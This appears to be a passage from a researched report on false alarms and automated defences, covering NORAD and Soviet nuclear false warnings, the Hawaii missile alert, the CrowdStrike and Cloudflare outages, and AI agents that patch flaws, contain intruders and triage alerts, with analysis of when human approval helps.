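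| Missile Attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

The conferences averaged about seven a day. Most were routine, and only 147 examined a possible threat to North America. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, lists a fifth Threat Assessment Conference, on 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says the alarm did not reach that level.

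One of the four conferences concerned real missiles, launched during a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980. The possible paths of one track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in the Soviet Far East (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

Handling repeated false warnings taught the duty officers how unlikely a warning was to be real. It could also have taught them to dismiss a real attack, a danger Defense Secretary Harold Brown raised with President Jimmy Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

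### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A simulation intended for testing had got into the live warning system. Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, since test software had "inexplicably transferred" to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

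The officers could not tell from this warning's appearance that it was false. The simulation imitated a Soviet attack, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that there was "no mistaking the signatures" of an all-out strike. But according to Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on with *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally but showed no missiles. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.

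The fact that the sensors detected nothing was strong evidence against an attack because the officers knew the equipment was running. The crew of USS Gettysburg could not be sure of that about their IFF set in 2024.

By the time the conference ended, ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, but he was not aboard. Brown wrote that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says instead that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert. Brown's account is probably the better evidence because he was writing secretly to the president within weeks of the event, although he had reason to sound reassuring.

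### June 1980: a chip that inserted twos

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980 a faulty 46-cent chip in the device that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff saw nothing unusual and could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

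On 28 May 1980, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began to investigate. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. The times below are mostly from Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the night from declassified records that are not always consistent.

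| Eastern time, a.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:29 | The screen has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
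| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

At one point a screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the posts' screens did not match.

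SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft, and *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains why. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air. By the time of these warnings they waited on the ground, where a real attack could destroy them, so crews had to get ready at any warning, however unlikely it was to be real. This fits the threshold rule, since starting an engine needlessly does little harm. The Americans demanded more evidence for each more serious step, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode could launch as soon as it had labelled a target.

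Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure for that conference included getting command aircraft to safety, so the Pacific Command's plane took off even though nobody believed the data. Podvig finds the senators' explanation far too generous. He sees no good reason for either conference, and thinks the officers kept to their checklists because the checklists included no way to say that they did not trust the machine. On this reading, people correctly judged within minutes that there was no attack, then spent another half hour following their procedures.

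The events of 6 June support him. NORAD returned its live computers to their 3 June configuration to find the fault, but left them connected to the other posts. The twos came back, a software fix failed to catch them, and SAC's crews ran to their aircraft again. A Missile Display Conference determined within about two minutes that the warning was false, but SAC took another 13 minutes to end its alert.

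### The audit and the repairs

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that its cause could not recur and that the system's performance was reassuring. In June he wrote that the new failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and called the situation "very serious".

GAO blamed procedural errors and poor software design. NORAD had run tests on its live system, and its computers did not check that an outgoing warning matched the data it was based on. In response, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million. It added software to trace each message, gave its own staff a screen showing what they were sending, and replaced the zero-filled warnings with ordinary test messages.

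The most important change for the bomber crews was a new rule at SAC, which had previously readied its forces before a warning was checked. According to a July 1980 NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would now wait until either NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or sensor data supported it.

GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reports that false events were still occurring after the repairs. But Bruce Blair, a nuclear-command specialist cited by the National Security Archive, wrote that the failures after 1980 did not set off alert measures. This is modest evidence that confirming warnings before acting on them did more good than trying to build a computer that never failed.

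Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, while the GAO said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because a premature reaction could have meant bombers taking off without attacking.

### September 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket flames. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later said in an interview carried by the Sun Journal that 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards him, and that he ordered them back to their seats.

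The computer had already alerted the general staff. Petrov decided within about five minutes that the warning was false and told his superiors so. He later said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut" (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Peace Magazine, 2000).

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false was the number of missiles, because he expected a real American attack to be a barrage large enough to cripple the country. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The lack of radar detections can't have been much evidence at first, since radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes after the satellites did. It was good confirmation later, but he had to decide before then. These reasons come from his own recollections, and there is no public Soviet inquiry comparable to the American ones to check them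 against.

It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. Several levels of command stood between him and a decision to retaliate, and any of them might have rejected the alarm. Soviet planning at the time also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before retaliating. On a warning alone, the leadership would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary order that made the forces ready to retaliate. Petrov knew none of this for certain, and he contradicted a computer whose designers were proud that it needed no human judgement. Tensions were also high that month because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

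### Luck, survivors and time

Petrov's best argument depended on the satellites reporting only a few missiles. If they had reported hundreds, as NORAD's screens did in 1979, the same reasoning would have led him to conclude that the attack was real. It would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. Hart and Goldwater were similarly worried about 1980, and asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could have coped if a real attack had followed.

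The good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each of the 147 possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 had had a 1% chance of ending in a mistaken launch, there would still have been about a 23% chance that none did. Most of the 147 were probably easy to dismiss, so the four that reached senior officers are a better test, but four is too few to show much. A procedure that failed one time in five would still handle four alarms safely about 41% of the time. These counts also come from a Senate report that might not exist if one of the alarms had led to nuclear war.

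None of the American alarms came during a confrontation on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that officers might have reacted more strongly during such a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm. Officers who thought war more likely would have found the same screens more convincing. Sagan also thinks that blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes let officials avoid harder questions about how they had designed the system.

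Even the precautions carried some risk, because the other side could notice them. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, an official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

An air-defence crew with less than a minute to decide whether to fire has no time for a conference, but it might have time to check a second sensor. In 1979 officers saw in under a minute that NORAD's display and the sensors disagreed, because they already had both in front of them. They spent most of the remaining time confirming this with others.

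### Hawaii: quick to send, slow to retract

By early 2018 North Korea had tested missiles that could probably reach Hawaii in about 20 minutes. To warn people quickly, the state's emergency agency let a single officer send a ready-made alert to phones and broadcasters across the state by choosing it from a menu and clicking once more to confirm.

On the morning of 13 January, a supervisor began an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recorded call, supposedly from the US military's Pacific Command. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer at the controls later said he had believed the attack was real. At 8:07 he sent the live alert, which warned people of an incoming missile and told them to seek shelter.

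The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees public alerting in the United States, investigated. The state learned from Pacific Command within about three minutes that there was no missile, but this independent check came after the alert, and the state agency had no prepared way to pass the answer on. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency posted a correction on social media at about 8:20. It had never planned for a false alert, so before staff could send a correction to phones, they had to choose a message type, consult federal officials and write the text themselves. That correction arrived at 8:45, long after a real missile would have landed.

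The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver later studied posts by nearly 15,000 Twitter users in Hawaii. Anxious language increased while the alert was in force, and among people who had been calm beforehand it took more than a day to settle. Word counts are a rough measure of distress, and they don't include any injuries people suffered while rushing to shelter.

Afterwards, the agency required two people to send an alert and wrote a correction in advance. A second person could well have stopped this false alert, since colleagues in the room had heard the word "exercise". A prepared correction helps whatever the cause of the mistake. If officials can withdraw a false alert in two minutes instead of 38, they can also justify warning the public on weaker evidence.

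## Security updates that shut down what they protected: CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 18 November and 5 December 2025, changes at Cloudflare, which filters attacks out of traffic to websites, blocked much of the legitimate traffic as well. In all three outages, a single fault spread to a huge number of machines almost at once. No attacker caused them, and none began with a false alarm.

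### Why security software runs so deep

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch other programs and stop them if necessary. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which has complete control of the machine. Security engineers explained to Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, why security software runs there. Windows can notify software in the kernel of a new program early enough for the software to stop that program before it does anything. Security software outside the kernel is notified only afterwards, which may be too late. It also has no more authority than the malware it is supposed to stop, so the malware can try to shut it down. Falcon's kernel component loads early in start-up to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

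The drawback of running security software in the kernel is that if it crashes, it brings down the whole computer, whereas Windows closes an ordinary application that crashes and carries on.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. It released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out files containing patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. These files went to all customers at once, including any hospital that had stayed a version behind as a precaution. CrowdStrike classed them as data, not code, and used them to keep up with attackers, who change their methods faster than a company can release new software.

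### Twenty-one inputs and twenty values

The faulty file dealt with named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers can abuse. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for describing such abuse. Each pattern built on the template has one criterion for each piece of information about an event. The template's definition listed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

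The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had the wildcard, and so did the first four patterns it released, in March and April. On 19 July the luck ran out:

1. CrowdStrike prepared two new patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st position.
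2. A program called the Content Validator compared the file with the template's definition. The definition called for 21 inputs, so the file passed.
3. At 04:09 UTC CrowdStrike released the file.
4. The next time Windows notified a sensor that programs were communicating, the sensor tried to examine the 21st value.
5. It had only 20, so it read past the end of the list, at a memory address that was not valid.
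6. Windows detected an invalid read inside the kernel and halted the computer.

A bounds check, a line or two of code that stops a program from reading past the end of a list, would have prevented the crash. Loading the new file on one real computer before release would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike released the file without that test, partly because of what it calls "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and partly because earlier files had worked.

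Neither the validator's approval nor the earlier files' success was good evidence that the new file was safe. The validator assumed that the template's definition was correct, but that definition was one side of the mismatch. The earlier files had never used the 21st value. Like the Patriot radars that seemed to confirm one another's false missiles in 2003, the checks could miss the same fault, so passing several of them was little more evidence of safety than passing one.

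### Hospitals, airlines and emergency services

The estimate of 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The disruption was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some factories and ports closed briefly, and emergency services in several countries had trouble operating. Geller puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, at more than $5 billion. The US government investigated Delta Air Lines over its prolonged disruption and closed the case in 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

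The best measurements come from hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a system that was already scanning American hospitals' internet-facing computers for signs of ransomware, so they could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, they judged that 239 directly affected patients. These included fetal monitoring, access to scans and the transfer of documents between hospitals. Most of the disruptions they timed ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

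Scans from outside can't show what happened on the wards, where staff may have worked around the failure. The study also did not count injured patients. Some of the 759 hospitals may have had unrelated faults that day, but such faults can't explain much of the total. One of the two methods, which tested connections to patient-record systems, found 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day beforehand.

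CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Tokar (2026), in *The 21st Field*, points out that this was how long the file was being delivered, not how long the outage lasted. The withdrawal protected computers that had been switched off or offline, but didn't help those that had already crashed. Many of these restarted, loaded the sensor early in start-up and crashed again, and someone had to go to each one and repair it by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online, which is within the normal weekly variation.

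### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program), and website owners can block requests with suspicious scores. The model relies on a list of traits, called features. Cloudflare rebuilt this list every five minutes and sent it to its entire network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

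Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made extra tables visible to the query that built the list, so the list filled with duplicates. Cloudflare's servers had set aside memory for up to 200 features, and about 60 were in use. When the list went over 200, the program reading it could not handle the error and crashed. Traffic that depended on the program stopped, and visitors saw error pages. ThousandEyes' *Internet Report* lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would be more than a tripling.

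Traffic kept flowing for customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, but the same bad file that took other sites offline gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked bots would therefore also have turned away large numbers of real people.

Cloudflare's engineers at first thought they were under attack. The network kept recovering and failing again, because every five minutes it could receive either a good list or a bad one. Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, and only the parts of the database that already had it produced bad lists. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down. An automated test detected trouble at 11:31, but the engineers did not stop the bad lists until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

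The precaution of changing the database gradually did not protect customers, because each bad list still went to every server. It also made the fault intermittent and so harder to diagnose. To limit the damage, Cloudflare would have needed to release the list itself in stages.

Cloudflare's own protections then hindered the repair. Turnstile, its tool for telling people from bots, guards the login page of the control panel where customers change their settings. Turnstile also failed, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not get in to switch off the broken service. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing a repeat, adds that in both outages its security controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. The plan puts the November outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but the original timeline shows about three hours between the first customer errors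 and the recovery of most traffic.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

In early December researchers disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites. It let an attacker run programs on a site's server without logging in, and the React team gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, TechInformed reported. Many website owners would need time to repair their sites, so Cloudflare tried to block the attacks before they reached those sites.

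Cloudflare's firewall holds the contents of each request in memory while checking them. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers began gradually releasing a change that raised the limit on what it could hold from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, to match what a common React framework accepts. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Because customers did not depend on the tool, the engineers turned it off with an emergency switch that reaches every server within seconds.

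Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule of this type, which works by running another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. In the older version of Cloudflare's software, this triggered a bug that had gone undetected for years. Sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned error pages for 25 minutes.

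Cloudflare was rolling out the urgent change gradually, but it sent a minor housekeeping change everywhere at once. After the November outage, it had promised to stop single changes from spreading this way. Cloudflare believed that work would have helped prevent the second outage, which came 17 days later, before the work was finished.

### One change, everywhere at once

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
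|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the change | Gather data on possible new attack techniques | Keep the bot model's list of features current | Turn off a test tool during a firewall upgrade |
| Hidden fault | The sensor supplied 20 values to a template with 21 | The software could not handle more than 200 features | The software expected results from a rule it had skipped |
| What failed with it | The whole computer | Web traffic through the server | Web traffic through the server |
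| Time until withdrawal | 78 minutes | About three hours | 24 minutes |
| Recovery after withdrawal | Hours to days, often by hand | Minutes for most traffic | About one minute |

In each case, the software ran where its failure would also stop the computer or the traffic it was guarding. It already contained the fault, which was triggered by an input that nobody had tried. The companies delivered the change almost everywhere without a small trial, so they discovered the fault on their customers' systems. Cloudflare recovered much faster because its engineers could still send a good file to their own servers, whereas many of the computers running Falcon could not stay on long enough to receive one.

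Having a person approve each detection would have made no difference in these cases, because none of them involved judging whether a program or a visitor was hostile. Having a person approve each release might not have helped much either. A reviewer at CrowdStrike would have seen a file that had passed validation and resembled four others that worked. On 5 December, Cloudflare's engineers were following a written procedure for the emergency switch, and once they used it, the change reached the whole network within seconds, too quickly for anyone to veto it.

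A trial on a few machines works better because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the fault. If a fault affects a share q of machines, the chance that a random trial group of n machines reveals it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

CrowdStrike's file could crash any Windows computer with a recent enough sensor, so testing it on a handful of those computers would have been enough to reveal the fault. For a fault that affects one machine in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 machines to have a 95% chance of finding it. The test group also has to resemble the machines or sites that will receive the update. Cloudflare's December fault affected only sites that used both the older software and a particular set of rules. If 28% of sites had that combination, a test on ten sites chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of revealing the fault, but a test only on sites with the newer software would have missed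 it, however many sites it included.

Staged release also misses a fault that has no effect during the trial. CrowdStrike had a staged process for version 7.11 of the sensor, which contained the mismatch, but nothing went wrong because no pattern had yet used the 21st value. Companies therefore need to stage every later change that might trigger such a fault, including changes to data and settings.

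### The argument for speed

Security companies have good reason to send updates quickly. CrowdStrike (2024) argues that regular updates let its products adapt to new threats, and trying an update on a few customers first delays that protection for the rest. A successful attack can also do far more harm than a bad update. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article about the CrowdStrike outage in health care, cites an average of more than 24 days of emergency procedures and a cost of $10 million when an attack forces a hospital off its computers. By comparison, most of the July 2024 hospital disruptions that Tully and colleagues timed ended within six hours.

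A rough calculation shows when a delay is worth it. Let f be the chance that an update is badly faulty, H the harm if it reaches everyone at once, a the extra harm from attacks for each hour of delay, and w the hours of delay. If the trial reliably catches bad updates, it pays for itself when

f × H > a × w

H is about $5 billion, counting only the losses of Fortune 500 companies. If one update in 10,000 were as bad as CrowdStrike's, a frequency invented for this example, a trial would save an average of $500,000 per update. An hour's delay would then be worthwhile unless attackers used that hour to do more than $500,000 of extra damage across all the customers. That seems unlikely for most updates, but it could easily happen when criminals are already exploiting a flaw as serious as the one in React.

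A trial can be short. CrowdStrike's file crashed a computer the next time its programs communicated in a certain way, and Cloudflare's errors on 5 December began as soon as the change arrived. A ten-minute trial on suitable machines would probably have caught both faults, and would have left the remaining customers exposed for ten more minutes. Faults that develop slowly, such as memory leaks, need a longer trial.

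The three changes that caused the outages also had little urgency. CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather information on techniques that attackers might be using. In November, Cloudflare could have kept its previous list of features and lost, at worst, some of the model's latest tuning. Its December change turned off a tool that had no effect on customers. Cloudflare has since concluded that near-instant delivery across its whole network is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

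### Remedies that limit the next fault

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added the missing bounds check within a week, then began distributing the repaired sensor. Those fixes address this fault and similar ones. The broader remedy is to release every new pattern in stages, pausing after each one to collect data. CrowdStrike designed the stages to catch crashes and sudden increases in false alarms. The report came out less than three weeks after the outage, so it describes what the company built but not how well it has worked.

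Customers can also now choose when and where they receive new patterns. A hospital might update its office computers first and those in intensive care a few hours later. This protects the hospital from a bad update but leaves its most important machines without the latest defences for longer. Customers who wait also depend on others to receive the patterns first, so the option can't replace a trial by CrowdStrike itself.

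Microsoft has tried to limit the damage from such failures in all Windows security software. It now requires the companies in its security partnership to test their products rigorously and release updates gradually. It has also built a platform that lets security software run outside the kernel. A similar fault there would normally crash the security program but leave the computer running, with less protection. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial of the platform for that July. In March 2026 Geller reported that customers might not see the results for years, but by 17 November Microsoft had made the platform generally available on Windows 11, according to its *What's next*.

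The new platform reduces security companies' reliance on the kernel but may not end it. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, which is working with Microsoft on the project, told Geller that he expects some software to stay in the kernel and some to move out. Engineers' original reasons for using the kernel still apply. Security software outside it may run more slowly and be easier for attackers to disable, and customers may turn off protections that slow their computers. The platform is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents more harm than it allows.

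Microsoft has also automated the repair that staff had to do by hand in 2024. Its Quick Machine Recovery feature downloads a fix from Microsoft when a computer cannot start. On the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, the feature is off until an administrator turns it on, according to Microsoft's *When threats rise, Windows security matters*. Businesses use these editions, so the feature will help in the next large outage only if enough administrators have already enabled it.

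Cloudflare finished its own programme in the spring of 2026. Its *Code Orange* completion report describes a system that releases most internal settings and data files in steps, monitors their effects and automatically undoes the release if something goes wrong. The company also gave staff backup ways into 18 important services and rehearsed using them with more than 200 people.

If a server now receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, some products let traffic through without the usual check (failing open) and others block it (failing closed). Failing open makes sense for a bot filter, because a few unwanted bots do less harm than a website going down. It would be reckless for a service that checks who may log in to a company's files. Failing open can prevent an outage, but it also lets an attacker who learns how to break the filter get past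 it.

Cloudflare says the finished work would have avoided both outages. This is believable, since either the stepwise release or the fallback to an older file would have contained the November fault. But it is the company's own prediction, and the report doesn't include how many bad changes the new system has stopped or how many customers each one reached before it was stopped. Those figures would be much better evidence than a few months without a global outage.

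A failure on 20 February 2026, before the programme was complete, offers a partial test. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare. Staff had removed these by hand when customers asked, but engineers automated the task as part of the programme. Their software was supposed to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, and the server replied with a list of every block. The software started deleting them all. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) noted the irony that a system intended to improve reliability had contributed to the incident.

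The program worked through its list and took about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks offline in 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, credit the gradual pace with sparing the other customers. At that rate, removing the rest would have taken almost two and a half hours more. The outage is evidence that slowing the spread of a fault reduces the harm, but not evidence for automatic rollback, because no monitoring system halted the deletions and a person had to find the cause.

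Reversing the damage took much longer than stopping it. Many customers could restore their own addresses from the control panel, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings. Engineers finished restoring those at 23:03, more than four hours after the deletions stopped. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, an hour longer than their timeline shows. They also planned to save copies of customers' settings, so that engineers could quickly return to a working version, and to automatically cut off changes that spread too fast or too widely.

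## AI systems that defend computer networks

Some security software must constantly judge whether something is hostile, a judgement that played no part in the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages. By late 2026, companies and governments were handing more of these judgements to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan and carry out a series of steps. Some agents repair software flaws before attackers can use them. Others cut off machines and accounts that an intruder seems to control, or pick out the alerts that a security team needs to review.

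### Finding and repairing flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the largest public test of automated repair, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, including some used in health care. In the final, seven teams' systems worked on these programs for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis in *SoK*. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system.

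A typical system first looked for an input that made the program crash, which proved that a flaw existed. To find one, it ran the program on many altered inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and had a language model read the code. A model then wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program, checked that the same input no longer crashed it, and usually ran the project's own tests before submitting the patch.

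Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA says the patches covered 68% of the flaws identified, but that figure is the share of all planted flaws, and the systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found.

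Individual systems were less dependable than these totals suggest. The second- and third-place systems both stopped working partway through. Another generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system reliably applying basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Models have become much better at this work since 2025, but a better model alone doesn't keep the surrounding software running.

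AI laboratories have built their own patching agents. By the time Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025, the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers reviewed every patch before it was submitted. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced the same month, proposes a patch for each flaw it finds, which a person must then approve. Anthropic's Claude Code Security, previewed in February 2026, also leaves approval to developers.

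Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has proposed a Cyber Shield that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Fully autonomous repair, one of the six functions it would need, does not yet exist, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC has set no timetable.

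### Containing intruders and sorting alerts

Microsoft's Defender software can already contain a suspected attack without human approval. Its automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from computers, email and accounts. When the signals indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way, the feature can cut a computer off from others on the network or suspend an account. Staff can reverse the action only after the harm has started, so this is a weak form of having a human on the loop.

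ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, advises letting AI agents isolate test machines on their own but requiring a person's approval before they isolate systems that the business runs on.

Triage agents review security alerts before human analysts do. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, announced in March 2025, examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious, dismisses those it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to an analyst. Closing an alert, like locking an account, is an action taken without approval, and a wrong dismissal can leave an attack undetected because nobody looks at the alert again.

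| Type of agent | What it may do alone | What usually needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Search code, prove a flaw, write and test a repair | Accepting the repair into the program |
| Containment | Isolate a computer or suspend an account | Isolating essential systems, if the firm follows ISACA's advice |
| Triage | Label alerts and close those it finds harmless | Deciding what to do about the others |

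### The case for machine speed

The NCSC argues that attackers using AI can "move at machine speed and greater scale", which leaves defenders fewer chances to detect them and respond. It says AI can already cut the time attackers need to study a target and find its weaknesses from weeks to minutes. Security companies make the same argument. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, the head of a start-up that sells AI for investigating alerts said that people could not possibly respond fast enough to attacks run by machines.

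The same article gives CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average for cybercriminals fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defence too, but it is well placed to measure breakout time because it investigates many real intrusions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest test of what AI attackers can do. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run used an estimated $50 of computing, according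 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not apply to the public versions. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows that a model can find and exploit a route through a well-built network very cheaply, but not how often a defender would have noticed or whether an automatic response would have stopped the model.

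Real attacks are also increasing. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen attacks rise as fast as software makers were issuing patches. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers' tools included cheap open models, so safeguards on the leading commercial models offer only partial protection. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so an organisation that fixes known flaws and protects its passwords can stop some of these attacks without giving an AI agent the power to lock anyone out.

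Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, accepts that attackers are getting faster but doubts that defenders can speed up to match them. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but a defender's agent often gets no such signal, because a quiet network may contain an intruder nobody has noticed. The defender also works on live systems, where a patch can take down remote access or a firewall rule can block a business function, causing the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

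### What approval costs in time

The time available for approval depends on how fast the attack moves. Suppose a company detects an intruder after five minutes, takes ten more to reach an analyst and gives the analyst another ten to check the evidence. It can isolate the first machine after 25 minutes, which is just under the 29-minute average but far too late for the 27-second attack. An automatic response would also be too late for that attack if detection took five minutes.

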